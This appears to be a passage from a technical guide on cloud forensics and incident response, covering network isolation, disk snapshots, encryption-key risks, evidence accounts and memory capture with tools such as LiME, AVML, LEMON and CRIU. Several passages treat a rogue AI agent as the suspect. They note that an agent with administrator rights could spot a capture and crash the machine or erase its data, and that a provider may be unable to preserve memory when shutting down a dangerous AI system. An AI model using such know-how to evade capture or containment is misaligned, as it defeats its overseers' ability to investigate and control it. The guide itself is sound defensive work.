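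ContainEC2Instance has "DryRun" on by default, as ContainIAMPrincipal does, so a responder in a hurry could forget to turn it off and leave the instance online. Responders should also leave the optional image off and take disk snapshots separately. AWS normally reboots an instance when it makes an image, which erases main memory, and it doesn't document whether the runbook prevents this. AWS also describes the image as coming before containment in one part of the documentation and after it in another.

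Neither runbook blocks DNS, and ContainEC2Instance relies on the unproven allow-all method to end tracked connections. A team that uses either one should add a network ACL rule and a DNS rule.

### Leaving a path for evidence

It is hard to collect memory from an instance with no network access, so responders usually leave one narrow path open. The ContainEC2Instance runbook lets them specify this path when they start it, as a list of allowed addresses, protocols and ports. AWS also recommends that an isolation group allow access only to and from specific addresses.

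One way to get the memory file off the instance is to let a single forensic workstation log in. The security group needs one inbound rule, allowing the workstation's address to reach the login port (22 for SSH on Linux). It needs no outbound rule, because connection tracking lets the replies through. The workstation can then pull the file over the connection it opened, while software on the instance can't start new connections. The workstation should be a fresh machine with nothing valuable on it, since the instance may be hostile.

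If responders have also added a network ACL, they must allow traffic in both directions, because an ACL doesn't track connections. They need one rule for traffic from the workstation to port 22 and another for replies to the workstation's temporary port, normally between 1024 and 65535. If they allow only the first, the login fails, and the failure is easy to mistake for something the intruder did.

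Responders can instead use the provider's management agent, which connects outward. On AWS, the security group must then allow outbound HTTPS on port 443 to the private endpoints for Systems Manager and the evidence store. Any DNS blocking rule must exempt those endpoints' names so the agent can find them. This path requires no login to the instance, but suspect software can use it too, so the endpoint policy matters more here than with the workstation.

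On Azure and Google Cloud, the rule with the lowest priority number takes precedence, so the "allow" rule for evidence collection needs a lower number than the "deny" rules.

Some teams collect memory before they isolate the machine. AWS's *Architecture overview* for its automated forensics system describes this order, which disturbs memory less but gives an intruder more time online.

### Checking the isolation with flow logs

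Flow logs record which addresses exchanged traffic, on which ports, and whether the firewall allowed it, but not the content. If flow logs aren't already on, responders should turn them on before isolating the instance, because the entries from just before isolation show which open connections need to end.

After the change, responders should look for allowed traffic outside the collection path. An allowed flow to an outside address probably means a tracked connection survived, and responders should block that address in the network ACL. Rejected flows are also useful evidence because they show that software on the instance is still trying to connect and which addresses it is trying to reach.

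Flow logs take time to arrive. AWS groups traffic into periods of up to ten minutes by default, or one minute if the tenant chooses, and then takes several more minutes to deliver the records. Azure collects its network security group flow logs every minute, and Microsoft lists verifying network isolation among their uses. Tenants can no longer create new logs of this type, so a team starting now needs their replacement, virtual network flow logs. Google Cloud records only a sample of packets, so its flow logs could miss a small transfer. Responders on Google Cloud can also turn on logging for "deny" rules to see blocked attempts.

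AWS's security groups don't filter traffic to the AWS DNS resolver or the metadata service, and its flow logs don't record it. An instance could therefore send data out through DNS without the traffic appearing in its flow log. AWS has a separate log of DNS lookups, which responders should check for long, random-looking names or a sudden rise in volume.

Ten minutes without traffic in the logs doesn't prove that a connection has ended. Many intruders' programs contact their controller only every few hours, and AWS may keep tracking an idle connection for five days. If the logs show a suspicious connection from before isolation, responders should block its remote address in the network ACL even if it has since gone silent.

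## Copying disks and logs

Once the instance is isolated, responders can copy a network-attached disk with one control plane command. Local disks take more work because someone has to copy them from inside the guest before the machine stops.

### How a snapshot works

AWS calls its network-attached disks Elastic Block Store (EBS) volumes. A snapshot of one shows the disk as it was when the responder requested the snapshot, according to AWS's *Create Amazon EBS snapshots*. AWS copies the data after the request, which can take several hours, and labels the snapshot "pending" until the copying finishes. Programs can keep writing to the disk during that time, but those writes don't appear in the snapshot.

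Roddie-Fonseca's *Cloud-Native Forensic Imaging Part 1*, published by the security training organization SANS, describes a snapshot as a copy-on-write operation. In general, a copy-on-write system keeps the old version of a block (a small, fixed-size piece of the disk) if a program overwrites it before the copy is complete. If a responder requests a snapshot at 14:00 and an intruder deletes a file at 14:01, the snapshot still contains the file, even if the copying runs until 17:00.

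A snapshot request completes in seconds regardless of disk size, but copying the data can take longer, although Roddie-Fonseca also writes that snapshots complete in seconds. Responders should keep the original disk and its encryption key until the provider reports that the snapshot is complete.

Requesting a snapshot is quick, so a team can do it just before isolation and cut the network seconds later, while the disk is still being copied. This helps if the intruder's program deletes files when it loses its connection. The QuarantineEC2Instance runbook instead waits for the copying to finish before isolating the instance. A sample response system from AWS saves the instance's settings and a screenshot of its console, then requests snapshots of every network-attached disk before changing anything.

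A second snapshot after isolation costs little because the first copies every written block and later ones copy only new and changed blocks, as AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work* explains. Nightly backups speed up an emergency snapshot for the same reason. They may also show the disk as it was before the intrusion, so responders should suspend any schedule that deletes old backups.

Google Cloud's instant snapshots disappear when someone deletes the source disk, so evidence needs a standard or archive snapshot. Google Cloud also allows at most six snapshots of a disk per hour. On Azure, Roddie-Fonseca recommends saving a full snapshot in a resource group that belongs to the security team rather than the team that runs the application.

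### What the snapshot of a running machine leaves out

Operating systems hold some recent writes in main memory before sending them to disk, commonly for up to about 30 seconds on Linux, and a snapshot misses whatever is still there. The snapshot is therefore like the disk of a computer that has just lost power, a state called crash-consistent. Most file systems can recover from this because they keep a journal of changes in progress. But the snapshot may lack the last few seconds of a log and the commands from an open shell session, since the usual Linux shell saves its history only when the session ends.

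AWS recommends pausing writes before taking a snapshot, and stopping the instance before taking a snapshot of its root disk. This is good advice for backups but not for preserving evidence, because stopping the instance erases its memory and local disks. Responders should instead accept a crash-consistent copy, rely on the memory capture for the rest, and record that the instance was running at the time.

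If the missing seconds matter, responders can take one snapshot, write the guest's pending data to disk (with "sync" on Linux), and take another. The first snapshot preserves the disk as it was before the command ran. AWS and Google Cloud can both use a Windows service that gets cooperating programs, such as databases, to finish their writes before a snapshot. This service depends on software inside the guest, so responders should use it only after taking an ordinary snapshot.

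### Taking several disks at the same moment

Separate snapshots of two disks capture them at different moments, which can corrupt the copy of a database. A database normally records each change in a log before it alters its main files, and tenants often put the log on a separate disk. If a responder copies the log disk at 14:00:00 and the data disk at 14:00:20, the main files may contain twenty seconds of changes that the log doesn't cover, and the copied database may fail to open or open with errors.

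This problem is worse with striped disks. Striping splits data into small chunks and spreads them across several disks, which then act as one faster disk. If the snapshots are seconds apart, a file that changed in between comes out part old and part new, and so does the file system's index of where everything is.

AWS has a command that snapshots all of an instance's EBS disks at the same moment. AWS's *CreateSnapshots* describes these snapshots as crash-consistent across the instance, and its *How do I create a snapshot of an Amazon EBS RAID array?* recommends the same method for disks striped together in a RAID array. Azure's restore points and Google Cloud's machine images serve a similar purpose, though a team should test them with its own disk types.

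The multi-volume snapshot command covers up to 128 disks, according to AWS's *Create multi-volume EBS snapshots from an EC2 instance*. If one snapshot fails, AWS marks the whole set as failed. Responders should then retry the command and, if that fails, take individual snapshots. AWS holds all the snapshots at 99% until the slowest one is done, so a set that stays at 99% usually hasn't failed. AWS treats the finished snapshots as unrelated, so responders should label each with the case number and the position of its disk.

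### Copying local disks before the machine stops

None of these methods work for local disks. Coordinated snapshots and EBS-backed AWS machine images don't include the data on these disks, and tenants can't detach a local disk and attach it to another instance.

To save such data, Google Cloud recommends attaching a network disk to the instance, mounting it, and copying the files across. The same method works on AWS and Azure. The provider carries disk traffic separately from the traffic that the tenant's firewall rules filter, so copying can continue while the instance is quarantined. Software on the instance can also write to the new disk, so responders should snapshot the disk as soon as copying ends.

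Copying time depends mostly on the disk that receives the data. AWS's largest eight-GPU machines have eight local disks of 3.84 TB, or 30.72 TB in total, and can send up to 100 gigabits per second to network disks, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*. At that rate, 12.5 GB per second, copying all eight disks to network disks takes at least about 41 minutes.

A single network disk can't accept data that fast. AWS's standard type, gp3, runs at 125 MiB per second unless the tenant pays for more (AWS, *Amazon EBS General Purpose SSD volumes*). AWS raised gp3's maximum to 2,000 MiB per second in 2025 (AWS, *Amazon EBS increases the maximum size and provisioned performance of General Purpose*, 2025). The faster io2 Block Express type reaches 4,000 MiB per second (AWS, *Amazon EBS Provisioned IOPS SSD volumes*).

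| Where the 30.72 TB goes | Speed | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|
| One gp3 disk with default settings | 125 MiB/s | 65 hours |
| One gp3 disk at its maximum | 2,000 MiB/s | 4 hours |
| One io2 Block Express disk at its maximum | 4,000 MiB/s | 2 hours |
| Eight gp3 disks at their maximum, one for each local disk | 12.5 GB/s (the instance's limit) | 41 minutes |

A responder who creates one disk with the default settings will wait almost three days for the copy to finish. Real copies take longer than these minimum times, especially with millions of small files. The P6-B300 machine also has an ordinary network connection of 300 gigabits per second, according to AWS. Using it would cut the minimum to about 14 minutes, but would require a broad exception to the quarantine's network rules and a destination that could receive data at that speed.

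Often the team doesn't need to copy all 30 TB. If the tenant can prove it has 28 TB of training data and model files elsewhere, the team can copy the remaining 2 TB or so to one gp3 disk at full speed in about 20 minutes. It should copy the agent's working files, its transcripts and the containers' own storage first. Google Cloud says its own investigators collect targeted evidence from live machines because analyzing every system in depth is impractical at Google's scale. According to lecture slides on samsclass.info, this approach may miss deleted files, so the team should document what it did and didn't collect.

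Responders can recover deleted files by copying a disk block by block instead of file by file. On a running machine, though, the disk can change during the copy. If the copy takes 40 minutes, the last blocks are read 40 minutes after the first, and the copied file system may be damaged. Freezing the file system first prevents this, but it also blocks every program that tries to write to that disk, and a model server might crash and lose the contents of its GPU memory.

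Copying local disks disturbs main memory, so the memory capture should normally come first. If the two must overlap, the "direct" mode in some copying tools overwrites much less memory because it bypasses the guest's disk cache.

An administrative accident can also cause local disks to lose their data. Google Cloud lists disabling a project's billing, which stops its instances, among the events that cause local disk data to be lost. A finance department that freezes payments on a suspicious account could therefore destroy the evidence.

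### Limits of a snapshot as a forensic image

A traditional forensic image is a copy of every block on a disk, including those the file system marks as free. Deleting a file usually marks its blocks as free but leaves the contents in place until something overwrites them. Investigators search these blocks for recognizable pieces of files, a technique called carving.

Roddie-Fonseca's *Cloud-Native Forensic Imaging Part 2* warns that Google Cloud's snapshots capture only allocated space, so investigators can't carve deleted files from them. Google's documentation is less absolute, describing a snapshot as containing the parts of the disk that the guest has written to and not discarded. The guest discards blocks by sending the storage system a separate message that it no longer needs them. Google notes that some file systems don't send this message when they delete a file, which can make a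 snapshot larger than the space in use.

Deleted files may survive in a Google Cloud snapshot, depending on how the guest was set up. Many Linux systems send discards in a batch once a week, so a file an intruder deleted yesterday might still be there. Responders should take the snapshot before the next batch runs. They should still search it for deleted files, but finding none doesn't prove that none existed. AWS says its full snapshots include all the blocks written to the disk, and doesn't mention an exception for discarded blocks.

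To read a snapshot, investigators create a new disk from it and attach that disk to a forensic machine. They need to keep the machine from changing the disk. Google Cloud can enforce read-only access at the hypervisor, but Roddie-Fonseca notes that AWS and Azure can't, so investigators there must rely on the forensic machine's own settings. Even when a Linux machine mounts a disk read-only, it may write to the disk to repair the file system from its journal. A snapshot of a running machine usually needs this repair. On the common ext4 file system, the "noload" option skips this repair. If someone alters the disk by mistake, investigators can make a new one from the snapshot.

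Roddie-Fonseca recommends doing this work in the cloud unless the law or the team's equipment requires a local copy. Working in the cloud avoids a long download and keeps a log of every action on the disk.

### When the disk's encryption key disappears

A snapshot of an encrypted disk can't be read without the key. AWS encrypts the disk with a data key, which it stores in encrypted form. To decrypt the data key, AWS needs a second key, which the tenant controls through AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). The snapshot depends on the same KMS key as the disk, so if someone deletes that key, nobody can read the snapshot, including AWS.

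The loss can go unnoticed while the instance is running. The host unlocks the data key when it attaches the disk and keeps the key in hardware until the disk is detached, so disabling the KMS key has no immediate effect on the guest. But once someone stops the instance, it can't start again, and any new disk made from a snapshot won't attach. If the key can't be recovered, responders should leave the instance running and copy the files from inside it, as they would with a local disk.

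Azure, by contrast, shuts down running instances when a tenant disables a customer-managed key that their disks depend on. Responders on Azure should therefore never disable a disk's key to contain an incident.

Cloud providers delay deleting encryption keys so that tenants can reverse mistakes. AWS imposes a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, during which tenants can cancel the deletion, although they must then re-enable the key before using it. Azure's key vaults can retain deleted keys for up to 90 days, and Google Cloud's default delay is 30 days. Seven days is short for an investigation, so an intruder who schedules a deletion on the day of the attack could make every snapshot encrypted with that key unreadable before an analyst examines any of them.

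Early in the incident, responders should find each disk's encryption key, cancel the key's deletion if one is scheduled, and search CloudTrail for attempts to disable or delete it. They should then allow only a few people outside the affected team to disable or delete the keys. AWS tenants can do this with an organization-wide policy, which an administrator of the compromised account can't remove. The policy should still allow decryption, since the investigation needs it. Some Google Cloud tenants supply their own disk keys, which Google doesn't store, so responders must get a copy from whoever holds them.

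### Moving the copy to an evidence account

An intruder with administrator rights in the tenant's account could delete the snapshots, so the copies should go to a separate account that nobody from the affected one can control. Kauffman and Jakubowski's *Automate incident response and forensics* gives further reasons for the separation. It keeps the investigation confidential and protects other systems if something goes wrong during the analysis. An intruder may also have used up the compromised account's instance quota, which would prevent investigators from starting an instance there.

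If the disk is encrypted, sharing the snapshot isn't enough. The evidence account also needs its own copy under its own key, or the evidence will still depend on a key in the compromised account. On AWS, the transfer goes like this:

1. Check which key encrypted the disk. AWS doesn't let tenants share a snapshot that uses the default key AWS manages for them. In that case, first copy the snapshot within the original account, using a key that the tenant manages.
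2. Share the snapshot with the evidence account, and let that account use the key.
3. From the evidence account, copy the snapshot and choose a key that belongs to the evidence account. AWS decrypts the data with the old key and encrypts it again with the new one.
4. When the copy is complete, create a disk from it and confirm that the files open. Then withdraw the evidence account's access to the old key.

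Changing the encryption key means copying all the data again, which may take hours for a large disk. A disk that used the default key needs two such copies, but tenants can avoid the extra copy by choosing their own key when they create a high-risk instance. Google Cloud says responders can create the snapshot directly in a separate project on its platform, but they should still check which key the snapshot depends on.

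The people who collect evidence shouldn't be able to destroy it. Roddie-Fonseca lists six AWS permissions for taking a snapshot and attaching a disk made from it, none of which allows deletion. Kauffman and Jakubowski assign collection and analysis to different roles in different accounts. They caution that their framework isn't meant to produce evidence for use in court, which requires further steps such as recording hashes and locking the copies.

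### Logs inside and outside the instance

Some logs exist only on the instance unless the tenant has set up forwarding. They include the operating system's records of logins and services, the shell history, the web server's log and the output of each container. On an AI system, they may also include the harness's transcript of the agent's commands and the model server's request log. A snapshot preserves most logs stored on network-attached disks. It misses logs on a local disk or in memory, and some Linux systems keep their main log in memory by default. Kubernetes also deletes a container's log when it deletes the container.

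The provider keeps other records outside the instance:

| Record | What it shows | Usual default |
|---|---|---|
| Control plane log | Who created, changed or deleted instances, disks, keys and permissions | On; 90 days on AWS and Azure, 400 days on Google Cloud |
| Storage access log | Which stored files an identity read or wrote | Mostly off |
| Flow log | Which addresses exchanged traffic, and how much | Off |
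| DNS log | Which names the instance looked up | Off |

If a log was off during the incident, responders can't reconstruct it afterward.

Records kept outside the guest are stronger evidence than those inside it, which an intruder with administrator rights can edit, delete or forge. To change the provider's records, the intruder needs separate control plane permissions, and some records can't be changed even with those. For example, an AWS administrator can stop CloudTrail from saving new entries to the tenant's storage but can't erase the 90-day history that AWS keeps.

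A contradiction between the provider's logs and the guest's logs can be evidence. Suppose the provider's flow log records 40 GB leaving the instance at 02:10, but the guest's logs have no entries between 02:00 and 02:30. The flow log establishes that the transfer happened, and the gap suggests that someone removed the entries. To compare the logs, responders need to note the difference between the guest's clock and the provider's.

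Logs that the guest forwards elsewhere are partly reliable. An intruder who controls only the guest can't alter entries already sent but can make the guest send false ones from then on. Entries from before the break-in are therefore the most reliable.

Responders should copy the logs stored outside the instance to the evidence account before those logs expire. The copy should cover a period that begins well before the first suspicious event, and responders should repeat the export later to catch entries that arrive late. If another organization runs the model, its request logs may expire sooner than the others, so responders should send it a preservation request on the first day.

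Isolating an instance usually stops it from forwarding logs. New entries then stay on the instance, including any record of what the suspect software did when it lost its connection. The snapshot from the start of the incident doesn't contain these entries, so responders should take a final snapshot just before they shut the instance down.

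## Capturing main memory

A disk snapshot misses anything that exists only in main memory, such as injected code, decryption keys or an AI agent's working context. Responders can copy memory by running a tool inside the guest, or the hypervisor can pause the guest and copy its memory. The hypervisor makes a better copy, but tenants of the large public clouds can rarely get a hypervisor copy, so most teams need to prepare to capture memory from inside the guest.

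### Running a capture tool inside the guest

A capture tool has to read physical memory, which means all of the machine's main memory rather than the part that one program can see. Access to it goes through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Three free tools get that access in different ways:

- LiME, for Linux, loads a module (extra code for the kernel) and copies memory from inside the kernel.
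- AVML, Microsoft's tool for Linux, runs as an ordinary program with administrator rights and reads memory through an interface that the kernel already provides.
- WinPmem, for Windows, works through a driver, which does much the same job as LiME's module.

On a quarantined AWS instance running Linux, a capture can go like this:

1. The responder attaches a new network disk, made from a snapshot that already contains the capture tools, so the instance doesn't have to download anything.
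2. The responder sends a script through Systems Manager, and the management agent in the guest runs it with administrator rights.
3. The script mounts the disk and starts the tool.
4. The tool reads memory one page at a time, from the lowest address to the highest. A page is a small block of memory, usually 4 KiB.
5. The tool writes the pages to a file on the new disk or sends them over the network to a forensic workstation.
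6. The responder records the file's size and hash. If the file is on the new disk, the responder then detaches the disk and takes a snapshot of it.

Systems Manager stops a script after an hour by default, so responders should raise that limit when capturing a lot of memory. They should also avoid saving the memory image to the instance's own disks, where it could overwrite the remains of deleted files.

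According to Docs.rs' *AVML (Acquire Volatile Memory for Linux)*, AVML can upload its output file to Azure's storage service or to a presigned URL on AWS or Google Cloud. It saves the whole file locally first, so the instance needs enough disk space to hold it. AWS caps a single upload to a presigned URL at 5 GB, so this method will not work for most servers there unless the file compresses well.

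On Azure, a responder can start AVML without logging in to the instance. The responder creates an upload link, then uses Azure's control plane to install an extension that downloads and runs AVML on the instance. The documentation's example link expires after a day and only allows creating a file, so an intruder who finds it can't use it to read or delete evidence. The instance needs a network path to wherever the team keeps its copy of AVML.

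### What to prepare before an incident

The management agent, its replacement role and the narrow network path all have to work before anyone can start a capture. For AWS, Kauffman and Jakubowski list four private endpoints: one for storage, one for Systems Manager and two for the messages between Systems Manager and its agent.

Their framework also needs the AWS command-line tool on the instance. If the tool is missing, the framework's scripts download it from the internet, which an isolated instance can't reach. The framework avoids this problem by copying memory and disks before isolating the machine. A team that isolates first should install the AWS tool in its machine images or put a copy on the disk that holds the capture tools.

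LiME needs a module compiled for the exact kernel the guest is running, so an existing module may not load after a routine kernel update. Kauffman and Jakubowski's framework builds modules from a list of the tenant's machine images, and they suggest running this process whenever the tenant makes a new image. AWS's *Automated Forensics Orchestrator for Amazon EC2* also uses LiME, but without customization it supports only one older version of Amazon Linux.

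Even a correctly compiled module may not load. Secure Boot checks that a machine starts only trusted software, and common Linux distributions turn on a feature called Kernel Lockdown when Secure Boot is enabled. In lockdown's "integrity" mode, the kernel rejects modules without a trusted signature. Adding a new signing key requires a reboot, which erases the memory responders want to copy, as Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues point out in *LEMON*. The tenant therefore has to add the key when building the machine's image.

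It isn't clear how far lockdown affects AVML. According to Docs.rs, AVML can't capture memory when lockdown is on. Oliveri and colleagues also list AVML as unable to run on hardened Linux systems, but they attribute the loss of its main interface to a stricter "confidentiality" mode that no major distribution uses by default. A team can find out whether AVML works on its own machines by running it on a spare instance.

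LEMON, the tool that Oliveri and colleagues released, gets around integrity mode. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, checked programs inside the kernel without requiring them to be signed. The developers used it to capture the memory of a 32 GB machine with both Secure Boot and integrity mode on. LEMON also runs on Arm processors, which many cloud instances now use and AVML doesn't support. LEMON is new, though, and its own developers ran the published tests.

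Finally, analysts need a symbol file. A memory capture is a long run of unlabeled bytes, and the symbol file describes where a particular kernel keeps data such as its process list and open connections. Volatility, the standard open-source memory analysis program, needs a symbol file that matches the guest's kernel. Microsoft publishes this information for Windows. For Linux, teams usually build the file from the distribution's debugging package.

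Responders can build the symbol file after the capture, but the old package may no longer be available by then, so they can also copy two small files from the running guest, `/sys/kernel/btf/vmlinux` and `/proc/kallsyms`. Oliveri and colleagues adapted a tool that builds a symbol file from these two files alone.

### Memory changes while the tool reads it

Reading memory takes minutes, and the guest keeps running throughout, so the pages in the file come from different moments. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, set out three criteria for judging a capture:

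- Correctness means that the file is an exact and complete copy of what the tool read.
- Integrity means that memory didn't change between a chosen moment, just before the capture started, and the time the tool copied each page. A tool that overwrites memory as it works lowers the integrity of its own capture.
- Atomicity means that the file shows no sign of anything happening during the capture, as if the tool had copied every page at once.

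Suppose program A is using a page of memory at 14:00, when the tool copies the kernel's record of A's memory. At 14:03, A releases the page and the kernel assigns it to program B. The tool copies the page itself at 14:05. In the finished file, A's record points to B's data, and an analyst can't easily detect the mismatch.

Oliveri and Balzarotti (2025), in *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps*, measured how often this happens. They recorded every instruction that a virtual machine executed while LiME copied its memory, then replayed the recording to find each write that the kernel made. The machine had 4 GiB of memory and ran an Ubuntu desktop with a browser, an office suite, an email program and a PDF reader open but idle. They repeated the capture ten times, and it took about nine minutes on average.

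All ten captures contained errors. The researchers found between 3 and 569 inconsistencies per capture in the page tables, which record the pages that belong to each program, and roughly 2,000 to more than 20,000 in the other kernel records that Volatility commonly uses. About 23% of the records that Linux keeps for individual processes had at least one inconsistency.

In one capture, the office suite and the email program both appeared to contain memory that belonged to the desktop's display manager. An analyst could mistake that for code injection. Other errors could make a process seem to have fewer privileges than it had, or hide some of the files it had open. Oliveri and Balzarotti warn that many errors produce plausible results, so neither software nor an analyst is likely to notice them.

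Results on cloud servers could be better or worse than on this test machine. Cloud servers usually have far more memory, which takes longer to read and gives the kernel more time to change it during the capture. But their storage may be much faster than the emulated USB drive in the experiment.

Windows has the same problem. Rzepka, Ottmann and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Inconsistencies Are Normal in Windows Memory Dumps (Too)*, used WinPmem to capture the memory of an 8 GB Windows 10 machine 180 times. Windows keeps a record of each memory region a program uses and a count of those records. The researchers compared the count with the number of records present in each capture. They set aside one corrupted capture and found mismatches in all the others. The average rose from 122 mismatches on a lightly loaded machine to 963 on a busy one.

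They also paused the machine with a browser open and copied its memory from outside, five times in all. None of those copies had a mismatch.

Since activity makes the errors worse, responders should avoid starting large file copies or virus scans during a capture. Isolating a web server first may help because it stops handling visitors' requests. Responders can also take a second capture after moving the first off the machine. If signs of injected code appear in both, they are less likely to come from a memory page changing mid-capture.

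Analysts should be wary of conclusions that rest on a single link between two records. Instead of following links, Volatility can also search the whole memory image for data that looks like a process record. Of the 33 Volatility functions that Oliveri and Balzarotti checked, only this kind of search had none of the errors they tracked.

### How the tool overwrites evidence

A capture tool uses some memory itself, but saving the capture file to a disk does much more damage to the evidence. When a program writes to a disk, Linux first puts the data in a cache in free memory. Free memory may still contain data from programs that have exited, so a large capture file can overwrite evidence that the tool hasn't reached yet.

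Sending a memory capture over the network writes to far fewer memory pages than saving it to disk. On a minimal machine with 1 GiB of memory, Oliveri and Balzarotti found that saving a LiME capture to disk wrote to about 249,000 different pages, or 95% of the total, while sending it over the network wrote to 488. A write spoils the capture only if it happens before the tool copies that page, so the share of evidence lost is much smaller than 95%.

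Oliveri and colleagues measured that share more directly. They paused an 8 GB virtual machine, saved an exact copy of its memory, resumed it, and then ran each tool from the same starting state. On a minimal system, captures saved to disk differed from the exact copy by about 230 MB, or 2.7% of memory. Captures sent over the network differed by less than 10 MB, even though they took about five times as long. On an Ubuntu desktop, the differences were about ten times larger, but network captures were still much closer to the exact copy than disk captures.

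The choice of tool had less effect. Oliveri and Balzarotti found that AVML made the kernel write almost twice as much data as LiME did, because AVML passes every page out to an ordinary program and back. But when Oliveri and colleagues compared finished captures on disk, AVML, LiME and LEMON differed by at most 0.06% of memory. Teams should choose whichever tool runs reliably on their machines and give more thought to where it sends the data.

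If the network rules allow a forensic workstation to log in, the best method is to send LiME's output over that connection. Krug and colleagues' tool does this and includes a collection of prebuilt modules. AVML can't send memory directly over the network, so a team that relies on it should write to an attached disk, even though this overwrites more data.

### When the intruder controls the kernel

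Every tool inside the guest depends on the kernel. AVML reads memory through an interface that the kernel provides, and LiME uses the kernel's functions to find pages and send them out. A kernel rootkit can change either process, for example by supplying blank pages in place of the ones that hold its code. Gruhn and Freiling (2016) count malware among the problems that can make a memory image unsound, but add that it is unclear how often these problems spoil an image.

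A rootkit can also react to the capture. If it has administrator rights, it can see a new disk appear or a module load, and it can stop the capture tool, crash the machine or erase its own data before the tool reads it. An AI agent with administrator rights could do the same, since it can list running programs with ordinary commands.

Hiding from a memory capture takes more skill than hiding from an ordinary process list, so the capture is still worth making. Responders should compare the capture with the provider's flow logs, just as they would compare the guest's own logs with them. If a connection appears in the flow logs but not in the capture, the kernel may have hidden it, or the connection may have closed during the capture.

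### Capture from beneath

A hypervisor can avoid all of these problems by stopping the guest's virtual processors, copying the memory to a file, and restarting the processors. The copy is atomic because nothing in the guest runs while it is being made. Copying this way doesn't overwrite anything in the guest, and a rootkit there can't filter the result. The pause mostly appears to guest software as a jump in the clock, although remote machines may close their connections if it lasts too long.

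An organization that runs its own hypervisor can do this today. On QEMU/KVM, the open-source hypervisor that Oliveri and colleagues used for their exact copies, one command pauses the machine, another saves its memory and a third resumes it. VMware can include memory in a snapshot, and investigators can analyze the resulting file.

AWS, Azure and Google Cloud don't offer tenants a command that pauses an instance and exports its memory. But a tenant can run its own hypervisor on a bare-metal instance, which is a whole physical machine, or on an ordinary instance type that allows virtual machines inside it. An operator of AI agents could run each agent in a small virtual machine on such an instance. Firecracker, an open-source hypervisor that AWS developed, can pause one of these virtual machines and write its full memory to a file. The operator can then capture an agent's memory without the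 agent's cooperation on any of the three clouds.

### Hibernation and suspension

The closest thing that the large clouds offer tenants is hibernation (suspension on Google Cloud), but it comes with many restrictions:

| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Enable at launch | Enable at creation or while stopped | None for most guests; Windows and old versions of Debian need setup |
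| Memory limit | Below 150 GiB for Linux, 16 GiB for Windows | 64 GB for general-purpose sizes, 112 GB for GPU sizes | 208 GB |
| GPU instances | None listed | A few sizes | No |
| Other exclusions | Bare metal, local root disks | Discounted "Spot" instances, local operating system disks | Bare metal, confidential virtual machines |
| Where the memory goes | The root disk, encrypted | The operating system disk | Storage that Google manages |
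| Can the tenant copy it out? | Probably, from a snapshot of the disk | Probably, from a snapshot of the disk | No documented way |

The AWS limits come from AWS's list of prerequisites, and the Google Cloud limits come from Google's *Suspend or resume a Compute Engine instance*. The Azure memory limits come from a 2024 edition of Microsoft's *Hibernation for Azure virtual machines*, so teams should check whether Microsoft has raised them. According to Workspot, which sells virtual desktops, an Azure tenant can't turn hibernation on in an emergency because the instance has to stop first.

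Hibernation also relies on the guest. AWS signals the operating system, which freezes its programs and saves memory to the root disk, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 instance hibernation works*. Freezing the programs should make the saved memory more consistent than a capture from a running machine. But an intruder who controls the kernel can ignore the signal, or use it as a warning to erase evidence. Linux also usually discards cached data before it hibernates and doesn't save free memory, so the remains of exited programs are lost.

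To read memory saved on AWS or Azure, responders should snapshot the disk while the instance is still hibernated. If someone starts the instance first, the guest loads the saved memory and its programs resume. Analysis tools can read Windows hibernation files, but support for the Linux format is weaker, so a team should test the whole process on a spare instance.

Hibernation makes most sense at the end of an investigation, when the team has already captured memory and copied the local disks and may be about to stop the instance anyway. If the tenant enabled hibernation at launch, hibernating the instance instead of stopping it provides a second copy of memory with little extra effort.

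When a tenant suspends an instance, Google Cloud sends the guest a standby signal and then saves the machine's whole state, according to Google Cloud's *gcloud compute instances suspend*. The tenant can't download the saved memory but can resume the instance within 60 days and capture the memory then. A team with no working capture tool can therefore suspend the quarantined machine, prepare a tool, and resume the machine while it is still isolated. The tool should be ready before the machine resumes, because its programs start running again immediately.

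Suspension has risks of its own. If the instance has local disks, the responder must choose the option that preserves them. Suspension also uses part of the tenant's disk quota, so it fails if an intruder has filled that quota. If Google Cloud reclaims a discounted instance before suspension finishes, the memory is lost.

### AWS's claim that its staff can't read instance memory

AWS says it can't copy a tenant's memory on request, even though it controls the hypervisor. According to AWS, its Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor under its current instance types, has no mechanism for staff to log in to a host or read an instance's memory. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design for AWS in 2023 and reported no gaps that would undermine this claim. Hibernation on AWS is consistent with the claim because the guest saves its own memory.

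If the claim is right, AWS staff can't read the memory of an instance that is already running, even if the tenant urgently asks them to or a court orders it. AWS therefore can't capture the memory for a tenant who lacks a working capture tool, so the tenant has to do it from inside the guest, despite the errors and risks involved.

The claim matters more when the tenant is absent, unwilling to help or under suspicion. AWS could still cut the instance off from the network, preserve its network-attached disks and hand over its own logs. It could also stop the instance, but that would erase the memory. If the memory is needed, AWS's best option would be to keep the instance running in isolation while someone persuades or compels the tenant to capture the memory's contents. A provider that planned to shut down a dangerous AI system without the tenant's help should therefore expect to lose anything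 stored only in main memory.

This limit comes from AWS's design and internal controls. AWS writes the hypervisor, so it could presumably build a version that reads memory, though not during an incident. A provider would find it harder to read the memory of a confidential virtual machine because the processor encrypts it.

Google Cloud moves running instances between hosts, which requires copying their memory, so its hypervisor can read the memory of an ordinary instance. However, its staff may not do so for an investigator. Tenants on any cloud should ask the provider in advance whether it will capture memory, who has to approve the request and how long it takes.

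### Saving the memory of a single container

If the suspect program runs in a container, responders can save only that container's memory. The usual tool is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), which saves running Linux processes so that they can be restarted later. It freezes every process in the container and lists each one's memory regions, open files and connections. It then inserts a small piece of code into each process to copy out the memory, and removes the code afterward.

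Because the processes are frozen, the copy doesn't mix data from different moments. It is also much smaller than a full capture. If an AI agent's controlling program uses 2 GB on a machine with 256 GB of memory, responders can save the agent's working context in a small fraction of the time a full capture would take.

Kubernetes can checkpoint a running container through the kubelet, the program that manages containers on each node. The responder sends the kubelet a checkpoint request naming the container. The kubelet has CRIU save the container, writes an archive to the node's disk, and lets the container continue. This interface has been on by default since Kubernetes 1.30, but the node also needs CRIU and a container runtime that supports checkpointing. Managed Kubernetes services may not give tenants access to the interface.

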